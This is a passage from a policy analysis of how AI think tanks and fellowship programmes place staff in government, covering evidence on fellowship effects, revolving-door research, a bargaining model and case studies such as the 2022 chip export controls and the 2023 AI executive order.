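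In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to hold a government job. The gap shrank over time but lasted at least eight years after the fellowship began. Finalists more often went into universities, professional services or other private companies.

If this 30-point gap is the true effect of the fellowships, at least 30% of the placements are additional. If every fellow had been in government that year, 70% of them would have been there anyway and 30% of the placements would be additional. If only 60% of fellows had been in government, 30% of fellows would have been there anyway and half the placements would be additional. The invented example, in which 40% of the placements are additional, is consistent with this minimum.

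The 57% figure for finalists should be interpreted carefully because it includes anyone who worked in government at any point after the fellowship period. Elizabeth Linos said in an interview with Harvard Kennedy School that a fellowship may help people stay in government as much as it helps them enter. She also argued that slow, confusing hiring keeps people out more than a lack of motivation does. If she is right, an organisation that guides people through government hiring may do more to get them into government than one that only teaches them about policy. The study did not identify why the fellowships worked.

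Its results also may not carry over to AI think tanks. The researchers pooled the four programmes, so they give no separate result for the Presidential Management Fellows. They counted any federal, state or local government job, whatever its subject. The fellows also worked inside government during the fellowship, and some could move straight into a permanent job at the same agency. Horizon and TechCongress offer something similar to the fellows they place in government. A three-month research fellowship at GovAI or IAPS doesn't, so its effect on government employment may be smaller.

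*Independent Association of Postdoctoral Training with Subsequent Careers in Cancer Prevention* (Faupel-Badger, Nelson and colleagues, 2015) compared 119 alumni of a US government fellowship for cancer researchers with 85 applicants who had reached the interview but not been chosen. About 50% of the alumni worked in government, against 28% of the applicants. The whole gap came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which includes the institute that ran the fellowship. NIH employed 40% of the alumni and 11% of the applicants, while the rest of government employed 10% of the alumni and 18% of the applicants. The fellowship seems to have helped NIH keep its own fellows, but there is little sign that it drew them into government more widely.

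*Outcomes of the NCI cancer prevention fellowship program* (Sherrer, Faupel-Badger and colleagues, 2026), a later survey of the same programme, found that 88% of alumni worked in cancer prevention, against 59% of applicants who had not taken part. Among people without a background in epidemiology or public health, alumni were much more likely than these applicants to work in the field, but among people with that background, the two groups were about equally likely to. This is weak evidence that a fellowship adds most for people from outside a field, because only 16 applicants in the analysis had the background and some alumni may have gained it through the fellowship. If the same holds in AI policy, a fellowship would add more for an engineer who has never worked in government than for a former official.

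### How an AI programme could find out

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed out, using a regression discontinuity design. Many programmes score their applicants and admit those above a cutoff. People just above and just below the cutoff should be much alike, so a jump at that point in the share who later enter government would be good evidence that the fellowship caused it. A programme could run this study on past applicants, whose scores it already has and whose jobs are often on LinkedIn, but it would need their consent or another legal basis for using their data.

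Most AI programmes are individually too small to make a useful comparison between fellows and applicants who narrowly missed selection. With 30 people in each group, and around half of each group entering government, the margin of error on the difference would be about 25 percentage points either way. With 300 in each group it would be about eight, so several programmes would have to pool their records. The result would also apply mainly to people near the cutoff, and the strongest applicants may need a fellowship less.

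Rejected applicants may also enter government through another fellowship. Someone who just misses a place at GovAI, for example, may get one at IAPS. A study of GovAI alone would then find little effect, even if that person needed one of the two fellowships to enter government. That finding would be correct for a donor deciding whether to fund GovAI, but it would mislead a donor deciding whether to fund AI policy fellowships at all.

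Some evaluators prefer to choose at random among the best applicants, which would give clearer evidence. In the discussion of the audit, Kidd objected that admitting slightly weaker fellows is a real drawback when advanced AI may be only a few years away. That is a reasonable objection to random admission, but it doesn't apply to a study of past applicants, which doesn't affect who is admitted.

None of these comparisons would show who else could have done the job. To find out, a programme has to ask the host office, preferably before the fellow starts, since a supervisor who likes a fellow may later struggle to imagine having chosen anyone else. It could ask whether the office had money for the post, who its next choice was and whether it would have taken a fellow from another programme. Horizon's fellows and host offices already interview each other, so many offices should be able to answer.

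Think tanks that hire staff instead of running large fellowships could record career plans when people join. New employees would list the government jobs they had held or applied for and estimate their chance of working in government in three years. The answers would be rough, and plans change, but this information would help distinguish someone like Matheny from a graduate who had never considered government. Collecting it would cost almost nothing.

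No AI policy programme appears to have published a study of any of these kinds. Thomas-Walters audited 17 AI safety talent programmes, including Horizon, ERA and the Talos Network, which trains people for AI policy work in Europe. None had published a comparison group or followed up rejected applicants. Her audit did not cover CSET, GovAI, IAPS, RAND or TechCongress, but none seems to have published such a study either. Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps start charities, announced in *Training for Good* that an external review would estimate the counterfactual impact of an EU technology policy fellowship in October 2023. The results do not appear to be public.

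Programmes mostly publish outcomes without a comparison, or fellows' own opinions. In *Support Talos AI policy placements*, an appeal for donations, Talos reported that 58 of its 83 alumni (70%) had moved into roles contributing directly to AI policy and safety. A reader replied that their biggest question was whether Talos fellows did more good than the people employers would otherwise have hired. The Horizon fellows who spoke to Founders Pledge all felt that the programme had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. They may be right, but people are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, which analyses a survey of MATS alumni, similarly cautions that such answers are the alum's subjective view and "not a controlled estimate".

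Funders may have evidence on this question that isn't public. According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has done several detailed but unpublished investigations of MATS's impact. GovAI could probably run a near-miss study itself by comparing the careers of alumni in its new database with those of applicants it narrowly rejected.

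## How could a person in post change policy, and what does research find?

An official can change policy by drafting it, by deciding which problems get attention, or by choosing who advises the office. Researchers have found that firms can gain financially when their employees leave for government jobs. But researchers have rarely measured whether these moves change policy, and almost never for people from think tanks.

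### What an official can do

Suppose a researcher leaves a think tank that wants compulsory safety tests for the most capable AI models, and joins a federal agency. Her first chance to change policy may be writing the first draft of a rule, a memo or a section of a bill, because whoever writes it picks the definitions, thresholds and exceptions. Colleagues tend to argue about the parts they dislike and leave the rest unchanged. If she uses a definition from her old employer's report, the think tank has influenced the text. She might instead write a better one herself, which would help the agency but not necessarily the think tank.

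She may also affect the agenda. Senior officials have time for only a few subjects, so whoever suggests them and sets out the options has some power over the decision. She will probably rely on ideas she had before she took the post. The Belfer Center quoted Henry Kissinger's remark that high office "consumes intellectual capital; it does not create it". A think tank can therefore influence policy through a former researcher without contacting her again.

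A think tank alumna in government knows whom to call when her agency needs an analysis quickly. Her former colleagues learn which question matters and when the decision is due, so they can write something the agency can use, which benefits both sides. She can also get them a meeting or ask for their comments on an early draft. This access helps the agency only if the visitors know something useful, but it helps the think tank even if nobody changes their mind, because the think tank can tell donors about the meeting.

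A senior official can hire from their own circle, as Jason Matheny did when he brought Ben Buchanan into the White House. Axios' *Biden's shadow diplomats sweep back to power* (2021) described a similar circle in foreign policy. Two senior NSC officials had worked at the consultancy Albright Stonebridge, and other appointees had ties to the Council on Foreign Relations. Each such hire can add to an organisation's alumni count, even if the organisation had no part in it.

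An appointee's technical skill mainly helps the government office she joins. When the US government launched its health insurance website in October 2013, only 1% of the 3.7 million people who tried to register in the first week succeeded. President Obama turned to his chief technology officer, Todd Park, who had co-founded a health technology company. Hübert, Rezaee and Colner (2021) use this episode in *Going Into Government* to show why governments hire industry experts despite their possible biases. Such skill can even work against a former employer, since an official who understands AI testing can spot a weak argument in her old think tank's report.

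A posting can also benefit the person's home employer without affecting policy. The National Science Foundation (NSF) borrows scientists through IPA assignments, and people on these assignments made up about 12% of its workforce in the ten years to 2017, according to the congressional watchdog GAO. *Learning by Seconding*, by Kolympiris, Hoenen and Klein, argues that such postings let the home institution gain knowledge and contacts from the host. *The value of insiders as mentors*, by Hoenen and Kolympiris, found that academics who had worked at NSF also helped their early-career colleagues. A think tank might likewise do better work after lending someone to government.

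### What limits an official

Most opportunities to change policy depend on rank. A fellow in a Senate office can draft a bill, but the senator decides whether to introduce it, and both chambers have to pass it. A senior appointee can settle more questions alone, but only within what the president wants. An official who keeps proposing policies her superiors dislike will probably lose influence over the policies they would have accepted.

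The White House Office of Management and Budget also reviews significant draft regulations from most agencies and asks other departments for comments, and lawyers check the text. The researcher's definition may remain unchanged, or another department may insist on a different one. Even if her definition survives, several people will have approved it, which makes it harder to tell how much difference she made.

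Officials must also sometimes recuse themselves, or step aside from a decision. Federal ethics rules generally keep executive branch officials out of a specific matter, such as a grant or contract, if someone they worked for in the past year is a party to it, though agencies can authorise exceptions. The researcher could not normally help decide on a grant to her old think tank, but she could usually work on general testing policy, even if the think tank had campaigned for it.

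The better-known restrictions concern the revolving door, the movement of people between government and the outside bodies that try to influence it. They mostly apply to people leaving government. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the "Revolving Door" in Cabinet Departments* describes a lifetime ban on former officials representing a private party in a specific matter they worked on in government. Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden also issued orders restricting the revolving door, but administrations often grant waivers to former lobbyists. Hübert and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because a strict rule would deprive the government of expertise it needs.

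### A model in which the former employer loses influence

Hübert and colleagues built a mathematical model in which an official's former employer loses influence, contrary to the usual worry that the official will favour it. The model has three players: a policymaker, an interest group that wants a different policy, and an expert who works for the group and shares its views.

A policy in the model has a position, *x*, and a quality, *q*. The policymaker and the group disagree about the position, but everyone prefers higher quality, which is costly to produce. The players move in this order:

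1. The expert decides whether to join the government.
2. The policymaker decides whether to pay a fixed cost to build its own capacity. Without it, any policy the government writes has a quality of zero.
3. The group decides whether to offer a finished policy, and chooses its position and quality.
4. The policymaker accepts the offer or writes its own policy.

Each player's payoff is *bq* − *α*(*x̂* − *x*)², minus any costs that player bears. Here *q* is quality, *b* is the value of quality, *x* is position, *x̂* is the player's preferred position, and *α* is how much the player cares about position. The expert and the group prefer the same position. She gets no financial or career benefit from moving, and she cannot change what the policymaker wants.

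The group has influence because it can offer quality that the policymaker would struggle to produce. In return, it asks for a policy closer to its own position, and it offers just enough quality to leave the policymaker as well off as they would be on their own. If the expert joins the government, the policymaker can do better without the group, so the group has to make a better offer or give up.

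A worked example uses the simple cost functions behind the paper's charts, with *b* and *α* both set to 1. The policymaker prefers position 0 and the group prefers 2.2. Quality *q* costs the government *q*² and the group 2*q*, and building capacity costs the government 1/3. If the expert moves, she cuts the government's cost of quality by 60% and raises the group's by 10%.

| | Expert stays with the group | Expert joins the government |
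|---|---|---|
| Position of the policy | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Quality of the policy | 1.21 | 1.63 |
| Policymaker's payoff | 0 | 0.29 |
| Group's payoff | −2.42 | −3.39 |
| Expert's payoff | 0 | 0.19 |

Without the expert, the best policy the government could write would be worth 0.25 to it, less than the cost of building capacity, so it builds none and the group only has to match a payoff of zero. With the expert, the government's own policy would be worth 0.625, so building capacity is worthwhile. The group must now match 0.625, and it does so with a better policy that is slightly closer to what the policymaker wants.

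The expert moves into government even though she agrees with the group, because the gain in quality (about 0.42) outweighs the loss on position (0.23). She would stay if the government would not build capacity even with her help, since her skills would go unused.

Hübert and colleagues also consider whether the group could pay her more to stay. That also raises the group's costs, so the group again ends up with less influence.

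The result depends heavily on the assumption that the expert cannot change the policymaker's aims. If she shifts those aims towards the group's position, the group gains from her move. The public then almost always loses if the policymaker's original aims matched the public interest. The researchers don't claim to know how often officials shift policymakers' aims in this way.

### Does the model fit a think tank?

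The model fits best if the think tank mainly wants government to be more capable. When the Biden administration took office, CNAS (2021), a Washington national security think tank, publicly congratulated its experts and alumni who were joining, and its chief executive said the centre took "great pride" in them. The interest group in the model would have regretted losing them. A think tank that cares most about the quality of policy could welcome the result in the table even though its bargaining power had fallen, and its alumni count would then rise as its influence fell.

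Other parts of the model fit think tanks less well. The interest group produces quality only to win concessions, whereas a think tank's donors pay for research whether or not officials give anything in return. A think tank may also find it easy to replace a junior researcher, since GovAI received 18,000 applications. If the group in the example could replace the expert at no cost, the position would stay at 1.10 and only the quality would improve, to 1.84.

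Policymakers often have no settled view on a new technology, so an AI expert may influence what they aim for as well as how well they achieve it. This makes it more likely that the expert's think tank gains from the placement. A sponsored fellow may achieve little, however skilled, in an office with no time or budget for AI policy.

### What happens to the former employer?

Lobbying records offer some evidence on how employers respond when people they know enter government. Lee and You, in *Bureaucratic Revolving Doors and Interest Group Participation in Policymaking*, studied the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates trade agreements. They found career histories for 459 of 825 officials who served there between 1997 and 2017, and 195 of those 459 had earlier worked or lobbied for at least one of 167 firms and trade associations with an interest in trade.

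Lee and You compared each firm with itself over time, allowing for changes that affected all firms in a given year. Each additional connected official at USTR was associated with a fall of five percentage points in the firm's chance of sitting on a USTR advisory committee, from an average of 33%. The firm also filed about 10% fewer lobbying reports and spent about 39% less on lobbying. Officials who joined a firm only after leaving USTR had no such effect while they were at USTR, which makes it less likely that other changes at the firms explain the results.

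Rank seems to matter. The firm's lobbying spending fell by about 59% when the official had joined USTR on an above-median salary. For lower-paid officials, the estimated fall was about 25% and could have been due to chance. The falls were also clearer for officials with law degrees and for those whose political views were close to the agency's.

A fall in lobbying could mean that the firm had lost influence, as in the model by Hübert and colleagues, or that it no longer needed to lobby. Lee and You favour the second explanation, because an official who already understands a firm's products and legal problems can help it with less input. They didn't measure policy, but they suggest checking whether connected firms did as well as before when USTR decided which products to put tariffs on. Their results show that firms respond to having a former colleague in office, but not who gains from this.

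This may not apply to AI think tanks, for two reasons. First, Lee and You left out nonprofits and educational institutions, so an organisation like CSET would not have qualified. Second, USTR is unusually close to the lobbying industry. *Foot Out the Door*, a study of senior officials and others who shape policy, found that about 19% of those who left USTR became registered lobbyists, compared with about 6.5% across government.

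Egerod and McCrain (2023), in *Lobbyists into Government*, studied lobbying firms, which work for paying clients. Between 2001 and 2020, 815 lobbyists from 412 firms took government jobs, three-quarters of them in Congress. They matched each firm that gained a connection this way to firms with the same history of connections over the previous three years, and compared the changes in their revenue.

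A lobbying firm's revenue rose by about 36%, or roughly $320,000 a year, when one of its lobbyists entered government. The increase was clear for about a year, and then the estimates became smaller and less certain. Connections to Congress were worth about twice as much as connections to agencies. The extra money came from existing clients, who paid about a third more each, while the number of clients barely changed.

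Clients evidently thought the connection was valuable, but they may have been paying for information, access or reassurance. A think tank's donors might also give more when they see its alumni in senior posts, before any policy has changed. More than 35% of the lobbyists who entered government later registered as lobbyists again, and over half of these returned to the same firm. An official who expects to return to a think tank may likewise have reason to stay on good terms with it.

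### Do connections change decisions?

Most research studies people after they leave government. The best-known paper, *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012), found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. The fall was immediate and lasting, and larger for more senior senators. Lobbyists still know how Congress works after a senator leaves, so the loss must come mostly from the lost connection. Lobbyists' revenue also fell sharply in a separate analysis of a small group of senators who left unexpectedly, as Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) reported from an early version of the paper.

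Some of this activity doesn't appear in lobbying records. D'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2023), in *Shadow Lobbyists*, found that lobbying firms' revenue rose by 10–20% when they hired former members of Congress or senior staff who did not register as lobbyists. They note that unregistered lobbying may also take place at think tanks, but think tanks aren't in the data, so this method can't be used to estimate how much.

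Revenue shows what clients will pay for a connection, but not whether the connection affects decisions. The few studies that measure decisions have mixed results.

Dwidar and Thomas, in *The Limits of the Revolving Door*, compared the wording of federal rules with 1,849 comments that 50 interest groups sent to agencies between 2000 and 2016. They used plagiarism software to count words in matching phrases of at least six words, and accounted for comment length and text already in the proposed rule. Groups whose lobbyists more often came from government had no clear advantage in getting their wording into the final rule.

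The result is surprising, but it covers only one stage of rulemaking. Former officials may be most useful before an agency publishes its proposal, when outsiders can still affect whether there is a rule at all. Only 49 of the 749 lobbyists had worked at a federal agency, so the study might also have missed a small effect of agency experience. The sample included no think tanks.

McKay and Lazarus (2023), in *Policy Consequences of Revolving-Door Lobbying*, did find an effect on earmarks, the sums that Congress sets aside for named recipients. They studied more than 5,000 American colleges and universities over 12 years. Institutions that lobbied in a given year received 54% more earmarks and 24% more earmarked money. Hiring former members of Congress or their staff brought a further advantage, which was greatest for institutions that spent little on lobbying. Connections may be more useful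 for winning money for one campus than for changing a rule for a whole industry.

The prospect of a job can also influence decisions. Chicago Booth Review's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?* describes research on more than 10,000 US patent examiners and over a million applications. Examiners who left for industry had granted 10–16% more patents to the companies that later hired them. This is evidence about future employers, but for most placements the question is how much a past employer influences the official.

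The closest comparison is a 1979 study of commissioners at the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting. As Dwidar and Thomas recount, William Gormley found that commissioners who had worked in the industry were more likely to side with it, and later work supported a link. Unlike commissioners, however, junior officials and sponsored fellows usually have to persuade someone who has a vote.

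### Evidence on people from think tanks

No study seems to have measured how policy changed when someone from a think tank took a government job. The available counts can't separate an appointee's effect from that of the president who chose them. ProPublica's *Think Tanks*, a database last updated in 2019, lists 36 appointees in the first Trump administration who had earlier worked for or been paid by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In January 2018, Heritage calculated that the administration had adopted nearly two-thirds of Heritage's recommendations. The appointees may have helped, but a president who agreed with Heritage would probably have hired its people and adopted its ideas anyway.

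People may also hold their views before they join a think tank. The Libertarian Institute's *What Do Think Tanks Think?* summarises a foreign policy survey in which think tank staff were more hawkish than academics. Professors who had worked for the federal government were also more hawkish than those who had not. The researchers think hawks care more about influencing policy and so seek out jobs close to power. If that's right, an official who shares her old think tank's views may have held them before she worked there.

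There is better evidence that training can change what officials do. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, studied an intensive economics course that an outside institute ran for federal judges. Almost half of all federal judges took it between 1976 and 1999. The organisers admitted judges first come, first served, and the researchers compared each judge's decisions before and after the course.

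Ash and colleagues report that after attending the course, judges used more economic language and ruled against regulatory agencies more often. The judges also favoured weaker enforcement in antitrust cases and imposed longer criminal sentences. They were already in office, so these changes in their decisions came from the course instead of a placement.

The nearest equivalent in AI policy is probably GovAI's planned course for congressional and executive branch staff. It would almost certainly affect policy less, because judges decide cases themselves and staff mostly advise. But researchers could study it similarly, by comparing the memos and draft bills that staff wrote before and after the course. They could also check whether an office's drafts moved closer to a think tank's published proposals after one of its former researchers joined, and whether drafts from similar offices without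 such a person changed as much.

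## What do the documented AI policy cases show?

The best evidence that a think tank influenced AI policy concerns RAND and President Biden's 2023 order on AI, but nothing public suggests that a former RAND employee in government worked on it. Former CSET staff held important posts when the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, though it is unclear how much of the policy came from them. There is good evidence that a CSET adviser worked at the Commerce Department, Horizon fellows in Congress and GovAI alumni at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), but almost none that they affected a particular decision.

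One way to examine such claims is process tracing, which means following dated documents and testimony from an idea to a decision and checking rival explanations. Four questions apply to every case:

- Did the organisation publish the idea before the decision?
- Did one of its alumni hold a post with a hand in the decision?
- Do documents or participants link the two?
- Would the decision probably have come anyway?

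A report can't have inspired a decision that came before it, so dates can rule out a claim of influence. They do much less to confirm one, because a think tank that publishes a hundred proposals will see governments adopt some of them even if no official reads them. Having a former employee in the right office shows that the idea could have reached officials. To show that anyone used it, a researcher needs a participant's account or a document, such as an early draft whose wording reappears in the final rule. Even then, the think tank may have changed little if others were pushing the same policy.

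### The 2022 controls on advanced chips

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. *A Seismic Shift*, an analysis by the Washington security think tank CSIS, describes this as the most expansive export control action in decades. Part of the policy had been public since 1 September, when news emerged of restrictions that stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling China their high-end AI chips, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*.

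CSET's researchers had argued for stricter controls well before then. Carrick Flynn argued for them in a CSET brief in February 2020. Jason Matheny, then CSET's director, asked the House Budget Committee that September for multilateral controls on the equipment needed to make advanced chips. Saif Khan wrote repeatedly about the subject at CSET, and in March 2021 he told the Senate that such controls would help democracies lead in advanced chips.

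Several CSET people then went to the White House. CSET announced that Matheny would be coordinator for technology and national security at the NSC, and that Tarun Chhabra, a former senior fellow, would be the NSC's senior director for the same field. Khan joined the NSC as a director in April 2021, and Matheny brought in Ben Buchanan. Matheny left in June 2022, four months before the rule came out, so he could have helped prepare the policy but wasn't there for the final decisions. Khan was still at the NSC then.

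CSET meets the tests of publication and government placement, but the link between the two is less certain. The Washington Examiner credits Buchanan with a role in restricting chip exports and cites the news site Semafor, which described him as one of the policy's "key architects". The documents the Examiner obtained show how the White House hired Buchanan and who paid him, but they do not include drafts of the export rules.

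The Examiner also doesn't make clear which rule Buchanan helped design. It reports that the Trump administration later rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports", which appears to be the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion of January 2025. According to CNAS (2025), that framework capped exports of computing power to most countries. The October 2022 controls were separate and earlier. Buchanan may have worked on both, but evidence that he worked on one doesn't show that he worked on the other.

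The October 2022 rule also differed from what Matheny had asked for. He wanted the United States to agree with other countries on equipment controls. Instead, it acted alone and restricted chips as well as equipment. Officials may have started from CSET's ideas and gone further, or they may have reached a similar policy some other way.

There were plenty of other routes to the October rule. The United States had restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China as early as 2019, according to CNAS, two years before any of the CSET group reached the Biden White House. SCMP's *Biden taps ex-Pentagon official for China tech position* noted that Washington had also blacklisted Huawei, ZTE and Hikvision. Alan Estevez, the official in that headline, ran BIS when it issued the October rule and discussed it three weeks later in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez*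 (2022). He had spent 36 years at the Defense Department and is unlikely to have needed a think tank to interest him in China's military technology.

Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, made his own argument for the controls, saying that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies. He now wanted the largest lead possible in advanced chips. This went beyond the advice of the National Security Commission on AI, which had recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China.

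However, neither Sullivan nor the commission is a fully independent explanation. Chhabra worked for Sullivan and may have helped form his view. Matheny served on the commission, although he was one of 15 members and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it.

Some tightening of chip controls was very likely even without CSET. Its alumni could have had more influence on the timing and the technical details. For example, the rule defined a restricted chip partly by how fast it could exchange data with other chips. A dated memo in which Khan or Chhabra proposed that limit would be strong evidence of an alumnus's influence. If the limit also appeared in an earlier CSET paper, that would be strong evidence of CSET's influence too.

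### RAND and the 2023 AI order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. In Section 4, he directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop safety standards for AI. He also required companies building the most powerful models to tell the government about the models' training and the results of their safety tests.

Matheny, by then RAND's president, told staff at an internal meeting that month that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week. The Washington Examiner quotes the remark. Politico obtained audio of a RAND meeting and reported in December that RAND staff had shaped parts of the order. The Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon discusses those findings in Schreckinger's *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023).

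Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made the most detailed public case that RAND had influence, in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He cited Politico's report that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, and his colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4. He also cited a RAND spokesperson's reply that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

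These accounts disagree about how much RAND contributed to the order, but even the more limited account shows a direct link. RAND acknowledged sending recommendations for the order to the White House. None of the other organisations discussed here has publicly acknowledged a comparable role in a specific decision.

Matheny's remark is also fairly good evidence because he made it at an internal meeting, before the order came out. But a chief executive has reason to make his staff's work sound important, and "informed" could mean anything from supplying a paragraph of the final text to giving a briefing that officials found useful.

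There is less evidence for RAND's role than one would expect from the number of reports about it. Cruz's letter and DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) both rely on Politico for the claim that RAND helped draft the order, so they don't confirm it independently. Cruz also opposed the order and presented it as part of a plan to control speech.

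Cruz made one comparison himself, writing that the order contained all six recommendations that Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. The testimony came only six weeks before the order, and if Alstott was already helping to draft it, he may have recommended measures that he knew the White House was considering. CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, testified at the same hearing, but Cruz did not compare Murdick's recommendations with the order. If the order contained those too, the match would be weaker evidence of RAND's influence.

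RAND's leaders also wanted the government to license advanced AI, but the order required companies to report on their models, not to get a licence to build them. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published two weeks before the order, reported that Alstott had circulated a licensing plan in April 2023. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and stressed that it was not a RAND report. Matheny also recommended licensing to the House Science Committee. RAND's *To Regulate AI, Start with the Supply Chain* (2023), a newsletter from that August, promoted another proposal, which Matheny had made in the Washington Post.

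Matheny's remark about export controls probably referred to the "targeted updates" to the chip rules that the Biden administration announced in mid-October (CSET, 2023). In written testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Matheny had recommended strong controls on leading AI chips and the equipment for making them. But his remark is the only public link between RAND and the update, and the government was already tightening its 2022 rules.

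RAND had no alumnus in the right post. Matheny and Alstott had instead moved from the White House to RAND. Their knowledge of the White House, and of the people still working there, probably helped RAND get its ideas considered. Research on lobbyists also suggests that such connections matter, since lobbyists who once worked for a senator earn much less after that senator leaves office. A count of RAND's alumni in government would miss this route to influence, while CSET could still count Matheny's time in the White House as one of its placements.

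Biden would almost certainly have issued some order on AI without RAND. *Biden Issues Executive Order on AI Safety* (Klare, 2023) describes the order as a response to public anxiety after the release of ChatGPT. The administration had also already been working on AI. *Navigating the AI Landscape*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring written before the order, covers NIST's framework for managing AI risks and a public assessment, announced in May 2023, of leading companies' models.

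RAND is more likely to have made a difference to the reporting rules. The order applied them to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a number specific enough to trace through drafts. If a RAND draft from the summer of 2023 proposed that threshold and earlier White House drafts did not, RAND would have a strong claim to having originated it. Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail by 27 September 2024. A full answer, with the drafts attached, would be much better evidence than his letter.

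### Emily Weinstein at the Commerce Department

Emily Weinstein is a clearer example of a placement than anyone at RAND. She studied China's technology sector at CSET and then advised the head of BIS. Her CSET biography, *Emily S. Weinstein*, calls her a former "Commerce Department Fellow" at CSET and lists her government job as senior adviser on an IPA assignment. CSET could therefore have counted her as staff and as a placement at the same time.

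Her research covered a gap in the chip controls. A Chinese company that can't buy a restricted chip may still be able to rent time on one through a cloud computing service, often in a third country. BIS held that providing cloud computing was not an export, so its rules mostly did not apply.

CSET and CNAS published two proposals on cloud access in 2023, and Weinstein's CSET page lists both. The first, CNAS's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, advised against cutting off cloud access for China as a whole because this did not look feasible and could backfire, but it explained how the government might do so if it chose to. The second concerned particular military, security or intelligence users. CSET also planned to study "know your customer" rules, which would make cloud companies check who their clients are.

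Commerce proposed a rule of that kind in January 2024. It would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule is poor evidence of Weinstein's influence because of the dates below.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | President Trump orders Commerce to propose identity checks for foreign cloud customers |
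| May 2023 | CSET and CNAS publish their first proposal on cloud access |
| Autumn 2023 | Weinstein is still publishing work at CSET |
| October 2023 | Biden's AI order tells Commerce to propose reporting on large AI training runs by foreign customers |
| January 2024 | Commerce proposes both requirements in one rule |
| 8 May 2024 | Weinstein is in post at Commerce |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access to advanced chips |

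The public record doesn't give the date she started at Commerce. Her CSET publications include a comment on investment rules the Treasury proposed in August 2023. By May 2024, a conference speaker biography, *Emily Weinstein*, listed her titles at both Commerce and CSET. She may have arrived before or after the January proposal. Either way, Trump had ordered the identity checks more than two years before CSET and CNAS published anything on cloud access, and Biden's order had already settled the other main requirement.

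Other researchers were also sending BIS ideas. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, a comment submitted from GovAI, Heim and Egan (2023) argued that the government could control cloud access more flexibly and precisely than exports of physical chips, and recommended that it do so. CSET researchers were more cautious. Their *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule* warned that a new control could push customers to foreign suppliers, speed up China's efforts to make its own chips and leave the US government knowing less about Chinese AI. They thought these risks outweighed the limited benefits. They suggested that if BIS went ahead anyway, it should use its powers over what Americans may do abroad, either for China as a whole or for particular users.

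BIS eventually went much further than CSET had advised. Its November 2026 rule requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also covers Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. It applies to Chinese companies in general, whereas CSET and CNAS had recommended against a general restriction in 2023. It controls the chips that go into a data centre, while CSET's comment focused on what American cloud providers may do.

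It would be hard to credit Weinstein with this rule even if it had matched her research. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the NSC wrote it. By then a different administration was in office and such limits had broad support. In January 2026 the House had voted 369 to 22 to give BIS clear authority over remote access, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reported. In May, Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026) argued that the government would eventually have to limit cloud access if it kept trying to hold back China's AI.

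Weinstein may have had influence that these comparisons can't detect. Commerce imposed no general ban on Chinese cloud access under Biden. If she advised against one and her superiors agreed, she changed policy by stopping a rule, which leaves no text to compare with CSET's proposals. Her memos or her colleagues' testimony could show this, but neither is public.

Weinstein's later career fits the idea that CSET supplies government with specialists. She worked in two BIS offices and now directs the technology team at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, according to the commission's *Emily Weinstein*. Estevez, whose office she advised, has since joined CSET's advisory board, according to CSET's *Alan Estevez*, but his time at BIS doesn't count as a CSET placement.

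### Horizon fellows in Congress

Horizon says it takes no policy positions, so researchers can't compare a bill with a Horizon proposal. They can ask only whether a fellow influenced the bill. Critics have instead looked for the views of Horizon's funders, which raises a separate question about conflicts of interest.

In October 2023 Politico asked the offices that hosted fellows what they did. Its article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported these answers:

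| Office | Reply about its fellow |
|---|---|
| Senator Richard Blumenthal | Would not say whether the fellow was helping with his plan to license AI; said he makes his own decisions |
| Senator Martin Heinrich | The senator decides policy, and senior staff supervise the fellow |
| Senator Todd Young | The fellow works mainly on biotechnology and has limited involvement in AI policy |
| Senator Mike Rounds | No response |
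| House Science Committee | The fellow works on AI under the direction of policy staff |
| Senate Commerce Committee | The fellow worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act; the committee later hired the fellow full-time |

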